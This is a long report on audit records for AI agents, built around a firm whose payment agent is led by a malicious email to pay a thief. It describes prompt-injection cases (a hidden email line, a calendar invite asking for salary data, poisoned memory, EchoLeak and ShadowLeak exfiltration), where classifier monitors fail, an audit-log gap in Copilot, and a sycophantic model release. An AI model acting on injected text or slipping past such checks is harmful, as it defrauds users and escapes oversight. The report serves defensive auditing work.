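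Both papers point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites, as a model for giving identifiers to privately run agents. Without such identifiers, users of these agents might have to switch to a large deployer, even one that logs far more than they would like.

An agent could still avoid the requirement by using the bank's website as a person would. Tests that tell people from software become less reliable as AI improves, and checking everyone's identity documents would create a new privacy problem. So identifiers are unlikely to catch someone determined to hide. They are more useful to a deployer like Dana's firm, which controls its own agents and wants to know what they did.

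## How can the record show that an action was permitted?

A firm that traces a payment to `copy_07` and to Dana still doesn't know whether either of them had permission to send it. "Permission" can refer to what the agent was able to do, what the firm had authorised it to do, or what Dana meant it to do, and each of these needs a different record.

| Question | Record that answers it | In Dana's case |
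|---|---|---|
| Could the agent do it? | The credential and its limits, the list of tools | Yes. The credential could pay any account |
| Had anyone authorised it? | The delegated token, the firm's rules, the invoice approvals | Disputed. The firm let the agent send payments, but nobody approved this account |
| Did Dana mean it? | Her request, and anything she confirmed | No. She wanted the suppliers to get their money |

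Surapani and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email asks for a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment service then receives a valid credential and sends the money. An auditor who checked only the credential would find nothing wrong. This resembles what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone with no authority tricks a program into using its own.

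### Passing authority down the chain

Many services handle delegated access with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited use of an account without sharing the password. The program gets an access token, which it presents with each request. A token has a scope (the kinds of action it covers), an audience (the server that should accept it) and an expiry time. An extension called token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. Dana's run could use it as follows:

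1. Dana signs in, and the firm's login server gives the main agent a token that lasts an hour. Its scope covers reading invoices, reading mail and sending payments.
2. The main agent needs a sub-agent to search the mailbox. It sends the login server its own token and one that identifies the sub-agent, and asks for a new token that covers only mail.
3. The login server checks the request against its policy and issues the new token, which lasts five minutes.
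4. The sub-agent presents the new token to the mail server, which checks the signature, audience, expiry time and scope before it releases an email.

The token at step 4 might contain this, with invented values:

```
{
  "iss": "login.internal",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "mail.internal",
  "scope": "mail:read",
  "exp": 1773652680,
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent_mail_search",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent_payments"
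    }
  }
}
```

The `sub` at the top is the person whose authority the token carries. The outer `act` (for "actor") is the program using the token now, and the inner one is the program that had the authority before it. Under RFC 8693, a server should consider only the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. The earlier actors are there for information, so the inner `act` is mainly useful to an auditor. The standard also allows tokens with no `act`, a case it calls impersonation, and the mail server's log would then show only Dana.

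If the signature is valid, the token proves that the firm's login server allowed this sub-agent to read mail on Dana's authority until a certain time. Neither agent signed the list of actors, so it is the login server's record of the chain. The log should keep these contents but leave out the usable token, just as it should leave out passwords.

In Dana's case, the narrower token did not allow the sub-agent to send payments. But the sub-agent passed the false account number to the main agent in a summary, and the main agent's own token covered payments. Every token in the run was valid. Narrowing a sub-agent's token limits what the sub-agent can do itself, but another agent with wider authority may still act on what it reports.

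The token also omits the reason for the action. A scope such as `payments:send` doesn't identify the invoice, the supplier, the account or Dana's request. Surapani and colleagues make the same criticism of `email.send`, which doesn't specify a recipient or a task. Tokens also expire at a set time, so one may still be valid after the user has cancelled the task, or at the fiftieth step of a job that has changed since the first.

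The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol helps a little. An agent can start with a small scope, and the server can require a wider one when an operation needs it. Each increase could leave a log entry close to the action that required it. However, the protocol covers only the connection between an agent's software and a tool server, and it doesn't carry the chain back to the user. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

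### Recording the purpose

One remedy is to put the details of the transaction in the token. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), another published OAuth extension, allows this. The token for Dana's payment could include:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "invoice": "INV-2207",
  "amount": "4200.00",
  "currency": "GBP",
  "account": "0412"
}]
```

Here 0412 is the supplier's real account. A payment tool that compared these details with the call would have refused to pay 7731, and the log would show the mismatch. This works only if the account number comes from a source the email can't influence, such as the firm's supplier database. If the main agent had filled in the details after reading the sub-agent's summary, the token would have authorised a payment to the thief. Programs also need to agree on what the fields mean. Surapani and colleagues note that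 no standard provides a shared vocabulary or a way to translate a request like Dana's into such fields.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues propose using software to turn a plain-language instruction into access rules that a person can review. They also propose separate tokens for the user's identity, the agent's identity and the delegation between them. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, similarly argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that an agent should act visibly on a user's behalf and not impersonate the user.

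Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call with seven fields, so that one record holds both the authority and the evidence for using it. For Dana's payment, they would be:

```
principals:   Dana, her firm, agent_payments
operation:    send payment
target:       the bank's payment service
arguments:    £4,200 to account 7731
scope:        pay approved supplier invoices
time:         09:14, in session conv_8812
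provenance:   Dana's request, the invoice list,
              the sub-agent's summary, the email
```

A reader can spot the mismatch by comparing the fields. The scope covers approved invoices, but the account number came from an email. In the researchers' example, an agent may spend up to $1,500 on a flight to Tokyo next Tuesday and finds one for $847. They found no standard way to carry the delegation from user to sub-agent in the token, or to narrow "book the cheapest flight" to a charge of exactly $847. The researchers offer the fields as a vocabulary for comparing systems and have not tested whether auditors reach better conclusions with them.

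Payment companies have a stronger reason to settle this, because someone has to bear the loss. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed mandates. Shoppers sign the exact basket and price if they are present, or sign conditions in advance, such as a price limit, if they will be away. The protocol is for shopping, but Dana's firm could adapt the idea by having a manager sign each invoice's amount and account on approval. The payment tool would then reject any call that didn't match. If the manager signed only a mandate to "pay this month's invoices", the tool would have much less to check each call against.

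In the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which Surapani and colleagues review, the record starts with the person's authorisation and each agent adds a signed entry. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the record later. AIMS, an IETF draft on authentication and authorisation for AI agents, covers more of the problem and would preserve the user's context for audit. As of August 2026, it was an individual submission that no working group had adopted.

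A signature proves that someone with the key signed, but an auditor of Dana's payment wants to know whether a person understood and intended it. Surapani and colleagues think more cryptography cannot answer that. A model's reasoning comes between Dana's request and the payment, and it leaves nothing that anyone could sign. Surapani and colleagues suggest either formally proving that the action falls within the original instruction or asking a person before taking consequential actions.

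### Human approval as a field

Suppose the firm had chosen to ask, and Dana had clicked "approve" before the payment. Many logs would record this as a single value, such as `approved: true`. A more useful entry would be:

```
approval_of:   call_58
decided_by:    dana (person)
type:          single approval
shown:         "Pay invoice INV-2207, £4,200?"
covers:        {"amount": 4200, "account": "7731"}
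options:       approve, edit, reject
asked:         09:14:05.1
answered:      09:14:06.3
```

- **Who approved.** The entry should separate a person from a rule, a classifier or a setting that skips the question. Otherwise "approved" could mean that nobody looked.
- **What they saw.** Dana's prompt left out the account number, so her click can't count as consent to the new account. Without the `shown` field, the log would suggest that she had accepted it.
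- **What exactly they approved.** The approval should apply only to these arguments. If the agent changes the account after the click, the scaffold should ask again.
- **Which answers they could give.** *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some tools let the user edit an action before approving it. The log then needs both versions, or the user's correction will look like the agent's own choice.
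- **How long they took.** A reply after 1.2 seconds suggests that Dana didn't check the details. A long delay proves little, since she may have been making tea.
- **Whether it was a standing approval.** If Dana had clicked "don't ask again" in January, the entry should point to that click and give the wording of the rule it created.

The order of events also matters, because a checkpoint that appears after a payment records consent too late, as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37, but only 6 were clear about where in a run someone could step in. Companies may have controls they don't describe publicly, so these counts measure disclosure and not practice.

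Records of refusals need detail too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. If Dana had rejected the payment because the account looked wrong, an agent that recorded only "no" might try again with two payments of £2,100.

These fields add to a log's privacy risks, because they show how carefully Dana works, and her employer could use them to blame her. Shi and DiFranzo warn more generally that good records of an agent's actions can shift the work of checking onto users when it is too late to intervene.

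### How often people approve

Most of the data come from coding agents, which ask for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 5% of users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent.

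People describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The study suggests that developers who watch the agent and interrupt it when necessary look less closely at its requests. A quick approval may therefore come from someone who was supervising by watching the agent, which the approval record wouldn't show.

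A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. A better test is whether people refuse the dangerous ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

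The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than Dana would. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic alternative. Other work supports the result, though. In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in that file run.

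### What a logged click is worth

Anthropic's test gives a rough way to measure how much a click tells an auditor. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous, that people approve every safe command, and that they approve 86.4% of dangerous ones, as the testers did. Among approved commands, the dangerous share is then:

0.01 × 0.864 / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99) ≈ 0.87%

The approval lowers the chance that a command was dangerous from 1% to 0.87%. After 50 prompts, when testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands, it lowers the chance only to 0.95%. Such an approval is therefore almost no evidence that the action was safe.

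The record of an approval can still show that the system asked, when it asked and who answered, which could matter in a dispute over whether the firm followed its own procedure. The record is better evidence of consent if the prompt displayed the fact in dispute. A prompt that read "Pay account 7731, which is not this supplier's saved account?" would have given Dana a real chance to object, and her approval would be hard to explain away.

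People also appear to judge plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably about taste and not safety, but they show that users don't approve plans by reflex. A firm could ask for approval less often and keep a fuller record each time. Approving the plan is not enough for payments, though. Dana would have had no reason to reject "pay the approved invoices", because the wrong account wasn't in the plan.

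Written rules may not avoid the problem, because people often use them to hand the decision back to themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. Salerno and colleagues report that participants set most of their rules to "ask", and that the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative.

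### Automatic approvals

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans use auto mode by default, in which software makes most of these decisions. An action can go ahead because:

- the tool is on a built-in list of those that can't change anything
- a rule written by the user allows it
- it edits a file inside the project
- a classifier, which is another model, judges it acceptable

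A log that recorded all four as "allowed" would hide very different amounts of scrutiny.

The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its testers. It did worse on 52 real cases that Anthropic collected, in which its own employees' agents had gone too far, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

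To judge such a decision later, an auditor has to know what information the classifier had. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's own explanations. This makes it harder for a malicious document or a persuasive agent to influence the decision, but it also prevents the classifier from checking where a value came from. With Dana's payment, a similar classifier would receive the request to pay approved invoices and the payment to account 7731, but nothing showing that the account number came from an email.

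Any task given to a sub-agent looks as if a person had asked for it, because the main agent's instruction appears where a user's message normally would. Anthropic therefore runs the check when the main agent hands over the work and again when the results come back. The log should record whether each instruction came from a person or another agent.

### Policy decisions

The entry for Dana's payment read "allowed, no rule applied". Suppose the firm adds a rule in May that holds any payment to an account missing from its supplier list, and another malicious email arrives in June. The new entry might be:

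```
decision_on:   call_91
outcome:       held for approval
rule:          hold-unlisted-account
policy:        version 15, in force since 4 May
checked_by:    payment tool
compared:      account 7731 with the supplier
               list of 2 June
sources:       email msg_640, untrusted
```

The `compared` field matters because a rule can pass a bad payment by checking the wrong thing. If the firm's only rule had capped payments at £10,000, Dana's £4,200 would have passed, and an entry reading "policy check passed" would have been true but misleading. With the field, an auditor could see that the rule hadn't checked the account.

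A check's location affects what it can compare. Surapani and colleagues show this with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A check beside the model has the proposed email but not the source of its contents, unless the scaffold passes that on. A check in the email tool can apply a rule about outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted. A check at the email service finds a valid token. Only a check that follows the whole run can connect the email to the invitation, and a sub-agent might bypass that check by calling the tool another way. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several checks. Each should write its own log entry, because otherwise the log may record one refusal without explaining why the other checks allowed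 the call.

In their example, the system refuses the salary lookup and the email because both fall outside the task of summarising meetings and depend on text from an untrusted source. It doesn't have to recognise the invitation as malicious. After reading the refusal, the user can confirm it, allow the action once or permit a narrower version. That choice becomes an approval record like Dana's.

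The firm has to keep its old policies and their dates, as it does with the versions of its tools. Otherwise an auditor who started work in May might conclude that the payment tool had failed to apply a rule in March, when the rule did not yet exist.

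## How should the record fix which model, prompt and software ran?

By the time the supplier complains, Dana's firm may have changed the model, prompt and software of its payments agent several times. An investigator can't tell from the product's name which versions sent the money in March.

### What a model name leaves open

A model name can be an alias, which points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, or a pinned ID, which always refers to the same version. It can be hard to tell which one a log contains. Google Cloud lists `gemini-2.0-flash` as an alias for `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, but its alias `gemini-2.5-pro` is spelled the same as the version it points to. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated release of that model. The similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned ID, because Anthropic stopped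 putting dates in its IDs with that generation.

An alias can also mean different things in different places. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, `sonnet` means Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own service, Sonnet 4.6 on Claude Platform on AWS and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock. The model can change even if the user never picks a new one:

- If the safety classifiers of a Fable model flag a request, most often about cybersecurity or biology, another model takes over. This is a fallback.
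- A setting called `opusplan` uses Opus to plan a task and Sonnet to carry it out.
- If the user's setting is `haiku`, a session saved on Haiku 4.5 resumes on Haiku 5.5 once the alias has moved.
- Some users had saved the pinned ID `claude-fable-5` in their personal settings. Version 2.1.257 of Claude Code replaces it with the alias `fable`, which normally means Fable 5.1, and shows a notice once.

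A settings file is weak evidence of which model ran. For every model call, the scaffold should record the model name it requested and the name returned. It can also look up an alias before the run starts, using the request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*, but that lookup can't reveal a fallback that happens later.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and video games. Cheddar reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject. She suspected that someone had hard-coded the answer, because the replies were so alike. xAI confirmed an "unauthorized modification" the next night and admitted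 that the change had bypassed its code review, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). VentureBeat pointed out that xAI didn't disclose exactly what had changed.

It was the second such edit in three months. In February, xAI had blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change when Grok briefly censored answers about Musk and Donald Trump (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). A user who had saved every reply with the model's name and the time could not have confirmed either edit from those records.

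OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that several configurations ran under the name GPT-4o within one week of April 2025. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the previous May. After trying another on a small number of users, it began the general release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. This update changed the model itself and made it excessively flattering. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A conversation labelled "GPT-4o, 28 April" could therefore have come from either model.

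A case from 2026 involves no new model at all. Users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Dates in 2026 | What changed | Field that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | Reasoning effort |
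| 26 March to 10 April | In sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn | Scaffold version, memory settings |
| 16 to 20 April | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of the model's messages | System prompt |

All three changes affected Opus 4.6, but its pinned ID stayed the same. Because each change reached different users at different times, the result looked like a general decline. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause of the bug, partly because an internal experiment and an unrelated display change had hidden the bug from its own testers.

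### The configuration to record

For the main agent in Dana's run, the record might be:

```
config_of:         conv_8812, agent_payments
model_requested:   example-model
model_answered:    example-model-0115
fallback:          none
provider_print:    fp_91c4
sampling:          temperature 0.2, top_p 1,
                   seed not set
reasoning_effort:  medium
system_prompt:     4be1...09d7
tool_definitions:  a2f0...7c3e
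scaffold:          payments-agent 3.2.0
experiments:       none
memory:            this session only, shortened
                   above 150,000 tokens
safety_filters:    provider's default
```

The sampling settings control how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely next token. If the scaffold leaves a setting out, the provider applies its own default, so the log should record "not set" rather than a guess. Reasoning effort controls how long a model thinks before it answers. Claude Code sends this setting with each request, so a scaffold like it can log the value with almost no extra work.

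The tool definitions need their own entry because they can change without the firm releasing anything. If another company runs the tool server, it can reword a description at any time, and the model may then choose a different tool.

Memory settings determine what the model keeps from earlier in the session or from previous sessions. OpenAI found that stored memories about a user sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, so two people with the same model and prompt could have had different experiences. Safety filters matter because the provider may change them. If it adds a filter in April that would have stopped the email sent in March, an investigator who doesn't know when the filter was added might rerun the case, see the email blocked, and wrongly conclude that the log was false.

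A sub-agent needs its own record, since it may use a cheaper model and a shorter prompt. Within one agent, the scaffold can save the configuration once and then record only exceptions, such as a fallback.

### Fingerprints and the archive

The two random-looking strings in the record are hashes. System prompts and tool definitions are long and change rarely, so copying them into every entry wastes space. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* advises against recording tool definitions by default because of their size. The firm can instead archive one copy of each version and store only its hash with each call.

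Logging hashes and archiving each version of the texts once mostly answers the objection about storage. Suppose the two texts take up 80 KB and the firm's agents make 10,000 model calls a day. Logging full copies with every call would take 800 MB a day. Logging two 64-character hashes per call would take about 1.3 MB a day, plus 4 MB in total for an archive of 50 versions.

As with the hash of an email, the firm can check a prompt against its hash but can't recover the text from it. If the firm deletes its archive, it can only test whether any old drafts match. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, so the firm can't tell from a mismatch whether someone fixed a typo or removed a safety rule.

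Two details decide whether the method works:

- Many prompts include the date or the user's name, which would give a new hash every day or for every user. The scaffold should hash the fixed template and log the inserted values separately.
- The scaffold should compute the hash from the text it actually sends. If a log takes the version number from the approved prompt file, an edit that bypasses review, like the one at xAI, would leave the log pointing to the wrong prompt.

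xAI's own archive shows why the second detail matters. After the May incident, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt that told it not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that this text was missing from the published history, which xAI updated by hand. He recommended updating the archive automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. If each reply had also carried a hash of its prompt, readers could have seen that no published version matched, although they would still have had to trust xAI to compute the hash honestly.

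Most companies don't publish their prompts, and some will object to any outsider seeing them, because a prompt can contain trade secrets or the rules an attacker wants to get around. The firm can put the prompt's hash in an incident report and show the text only to an investigator. The hash still reveals a little, since outsiders can tell when the prompt changes and anyone with a stolen copy can confirm that it is genuine. That seems acceptable for a payments agent.

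### Why a rerun may not match

With the archive, Dana's firm could restore the March configuration in a test system and give it the same email, though the agent may pay the right account this time.

The same model and prompt can give different results, partly because of chance. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually uses a random number to pick one. Reusing a seed repeats the random numbers, but OpenTelemetry describes this as making the same result only "more likely".

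Removing chance altogether doesn't guarantee the same output, because computers round their results and the order of the sums affects the rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the order of the sums. Usually this has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

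The provider may also have changed its servers. Anthropic promises never to change the weights behind a pinned model ID, but makes no such promise about the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. It describes the effects of changing these as minor, but gives no measurements. It advises deployers who see unexpected behaviour from a pinned ID to suspect such an update first.

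The longer a run is, the less likely a replay is to match it. If each model call had a 95% chance of coming out the same, all six calls in Dana's run would match about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), and all the calls in a 50-call run would match about 8% of the time. These figures are illustrative and assume that the tools also return the same results, which depends on what the firm kept of the material the agent read.

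Each of Anthropic's model IDs has a retirement date, after which nobody outside the company can repeat a run on that model. The log of an agent that handles money will often be kept past that date.

### What versions make possible

Investigators can find out whether a change made the failure more likely by rerunning each version many times. This is more useful than an identical rerun, which they rarely need.

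Suppose the firm had released version 3.2.0 a week before the payment, and the archive showed that the new system prompt dropped the line "Take bank details only from the supplier database". The firm could run the old and new versions 100 times each on the malicious email, with a fake bank. If the old version pays the thief twice and the new one 40 times, the edit was a large part of the problem, even if no rerun matches Dana's run word for word.

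Smaller effects are much harder to find this way. Anthropic's length limits passed several weeks of internal testing. The company found the problem only after removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. To detect a fall in success from 70% to 67% with 80% reliability, a firm would need roughly 3,800 separate tasks for each version. Few firms will run that many, so comparing the old and new texts is usually a better place to start, which requires the archive.

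The hashes also help the firm find other victims without waiting for more suppliers to complain. If the faulty prompt ran from 9 to 30 March, the firm can search for every run with that hash and check where the money went.

Old versions can also become more useful later. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the code changes that introduced the reasoning bug, along with the related code, the model found the bug. Opus 4.6 didn't, and the human and automated reviews at the time had also missed it.

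### What the deployer cannot see

Dana's firm can record its own prompt, tools and scaffold completely, but it has to rely on the model provider for the rest. OpenAI's responses, for example, can include a "system fingerprint", which the record above stores as `provider_print`. A new value shows that something in the provider's setup has changed, but not what, and the firm can't check which components the fingerprint covers.

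Announcements are also unreliable. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and later admitted that its release notes gave too little information. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep a history of such changes for investigators, but a customer the size of Dana's firm has little power to demand one.

The firm can at least detect some changes itself. Each morning it could give the agent the same invented invoices, including one with a hidden change of bank, and log the results along with the configuration. If the agent starts failing on a day when the firm changed nothing, the provider is the likely cause, and the firm can ask it about that date. The tests use some model calls and catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. OpenAI had far more tests than any customer could run, and it still released a flattering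 version of GPT-4o because none of its pre-release checks measured flattery.

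## How much of what the agent read should be kept?

Dana's firm can restore the March version of its agent, but a rerun also needs the malicious email. The model, prompt and tools were the same for every supplier that morning, and only the material the agent read was different, so a log without that material would leave out the cause. Chen and colleagues' benchmark results also support keeping the agents' inputs, because their method found fewer of the faulty steps without them.

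### EchoLeak

Outsiders had to analyse EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, without the inputs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the security company Aim Security discovered it. In Aim's controlled attack, an email made Copilot retrieve other data and send it out in a form an attacker could read. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw.

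The public advisories describe what the attack could do. From them, Ezell and colleagues could infer that Copilot's scaffold had neither filtered out the email nor stopped the confidential data from leaving. They could not tell how those defences worked or what kinds of email would get past them. The table matches these open questions to the records Ezell and colleagues ask for.

| Open question | Record that would help to settle it |
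|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | The email as Copilot took it in, and the intermediate prompts |
| Did the model mistake the hidden text for the user's request, or recognise it and comply anyway? | The same prompts, and the reasoning trace |
| Did Microsoft's fix remove the cause? | Documentation of the defences, and the log of changes to them |

The customer may be unable to collect these records itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also covers ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The research agent sent the data out from the provider's side, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have shown no sign of it. Only the provider could have recorded what the agent read.

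### What counts as an input

An email is one of many kinds of text that can influence an agent. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), which proposes a defence against injections that persist between sessions, tries to list everything an agent's software can put in front of the model. Together with the sources covered so far, it suggests these groups:

- the system prompt and the user's messages
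- emails, web pages and search results
- files, and passages that a search retrieves from a document collection
- tool descriptions and the results of tool calls
- messages and summaries from other agents
- memory, meaning notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions
- details the scaffold adds by itself, such as settings, the contents of the clipboard or a snapshot of the current folder

The agent doesn't request the last group, so a log made only of tool calls might omit it. Such a log would also omit the tool descriptions.

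Memory complicates logging because the agent may have read the original text months earlier. Suppose that in January the agent had read the false bank details and saved a note, "this supplier now uses account 7731". In March it could have paid the thief without opening a single email, and the log of that run would contain only the note. Each saved note therefore needs a link to the run that created it and to its source material, information that researchers call provenance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists provenance for memory among the field's open problems.

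### What the agent could read, fetched and received

Suppose Dana's mailbox holds 9,000 emails and the sub-agent opened 12 of them. It then wrote a short summary for the main agent.

| Stage | In Dana's run | What a record of it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Could have read | 9,000 emails | How much data an attacker might have reached |
| Fetched | 12 emails | What the mail server released |
| Entered the sub-agent's context | 11 whole emails and the start of a long one | What could have influenced the summary |
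| Entered the main agent's context | One summary | What could have influenced the payment |

A model's context is the text it receives for one response. Text that never entered the context can't have affected the response directly, so the last two rows are the best evidence of cause. If a log lists only fetched emails, an investigator could blame hidden text at the end of the long email, even though the scaffold cut that text off before the model received it.

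Vispute and Kadam apply this principle in the Agent Execution Record and call it "retrieval provenance over availability provenance". Their example lists the search query, the identifiers of the three passages it returned and their total length of 2,840 tokens, but not everything the agent could have searched. That is the right priority, but the example still leaves gaps. It gives only the total length, so a reader couldn't tell whether the scaffold had shortened one of the passages. The passages themselves are in another system, which may have changed since.

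The scaffold may also alter text without shortening it. Many scaffolds convert emails and web pages to plain text, which removes colours and fonts. The white line in Dana's email would then look like any other line to the model, but an investigator who opened the original in an ordinary mail program would see a harmless note from a supplier.

For the sub-agent, a record of that email might be:

```
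context_of:    response resp_198, mail-search agent
item:          email msg_512
fetched:       09:13:21, 6,140 characters
converted:     HTML to plain text
entered:       all 6,140 characters
origin:        sender outside the firm
trust:         untrusted, under policy version 14
copy:          restricted store, in_0877
fingerprints:  d07b...96e3 (as received)
               8c2f...41aa (as sent to the model)
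```

The main agent needs its own entry, because it received a different text:

```
context_of:    response resp_204, payments-agent
item:          summary by mail-search agent
made_from:     msg_512 and 11 other emails
entered:       all 912 characters
origin:        another agent
trust:         untrusted, because of msg_512
```

The deployer may be unable to read some of the context, such as the encrypted item in Codex's shortened conversations. In that case, it can record only that the item was there.

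### Copy, pointer or fingerprint

A log can keep a copy of the text the agent read, a pointer (an address or identifier for finding the text again), or a fingerprint (a hash of the text). The choice matters most when the source changes or disappears.

| | Copy | Pointer | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is unchanged | Shows the text | Leads to the text | Confirms that the text is the same |
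| The source has changed | Still shows what the agent read | Leads to the new text, without a warning | Reveals that something changed, but not what |
| The source has gone | Still shows what the agent read | Leads nowhere | Can confirm a copy found elsewhere |
| Who can read the text | Anyone with access to the stored copies | Anyone with access to the source | Nobody |

Pointers are weakest for web pages, because an attacker who controls the page can replace it after the attack. An attacker can't normally change an email after it has arrived, but Dana can delete it. For a shared document, the pointer should identify a version as well as a file. Microsoft's documentation of its audit records for Copilot describes an identifier, a name and an address for each file, but no version number. If someone edited a file after Copilot read it, an investigator would have to use the time of the interaction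 to work out which version Copilot had read.

Logging formats also differ here. When an agent retrieves a document, OpenTelemetry specifies logging what is essentially a pointer to it. *RETRIEVER Spans* (2026), part of the documentation for another trace format, OpenInference, includes a field for the document's text. Two tools could therefore log the same search, and only one of the logs might still be useful after the documents changed.

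*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2025) describes a prototype that stores the source type, a trust level and a small hash, or fingerprint, for each piece of input, so that it doesn't keep sensitive text word for word. If Dana had deleted the email, the firm would need another copy, perhaps from its mail gateway, to check against the hash. That copy would contain the email's original formatting, so the record above has one fingerprint for the email as received and another for the text the model received.

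For most agents, I expect a mixture of full copies and pointers to work best, but the split should depend on where the text came from. A firm's own documents are often confidential and usually have a version history, so a pointer to the version and a fingerprint may be enough. Outside material is more likely to contain an attack and to disappear later. For runs that send money or make other changes that are hard to undo, the firm should keep a copy of any outside material that entered the context.

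### The gap in Copilot's audit log

A pointer helps only if the log contains it. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, from the security company Pistachio, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the customer's audit log listing it. Pistachio's Zack Korman noticed this on 4 July 2025 while testing a feature that relied on the log. He could reproduce the gap by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files unnoticed this way, and ordinary users could have triggered the gap by accident.

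Korman reported the problem at once. His account of Microsoft's response runs as follows:

- 7 July: Microsoft marks the report as "reproducing".
- 10 July: Copilot's behaviour has already changed, although Microsoft has not told him of a fix.
- 2 August: Microsoft tells him that a full fix will arrive on 17 August and that he may publish the next day.
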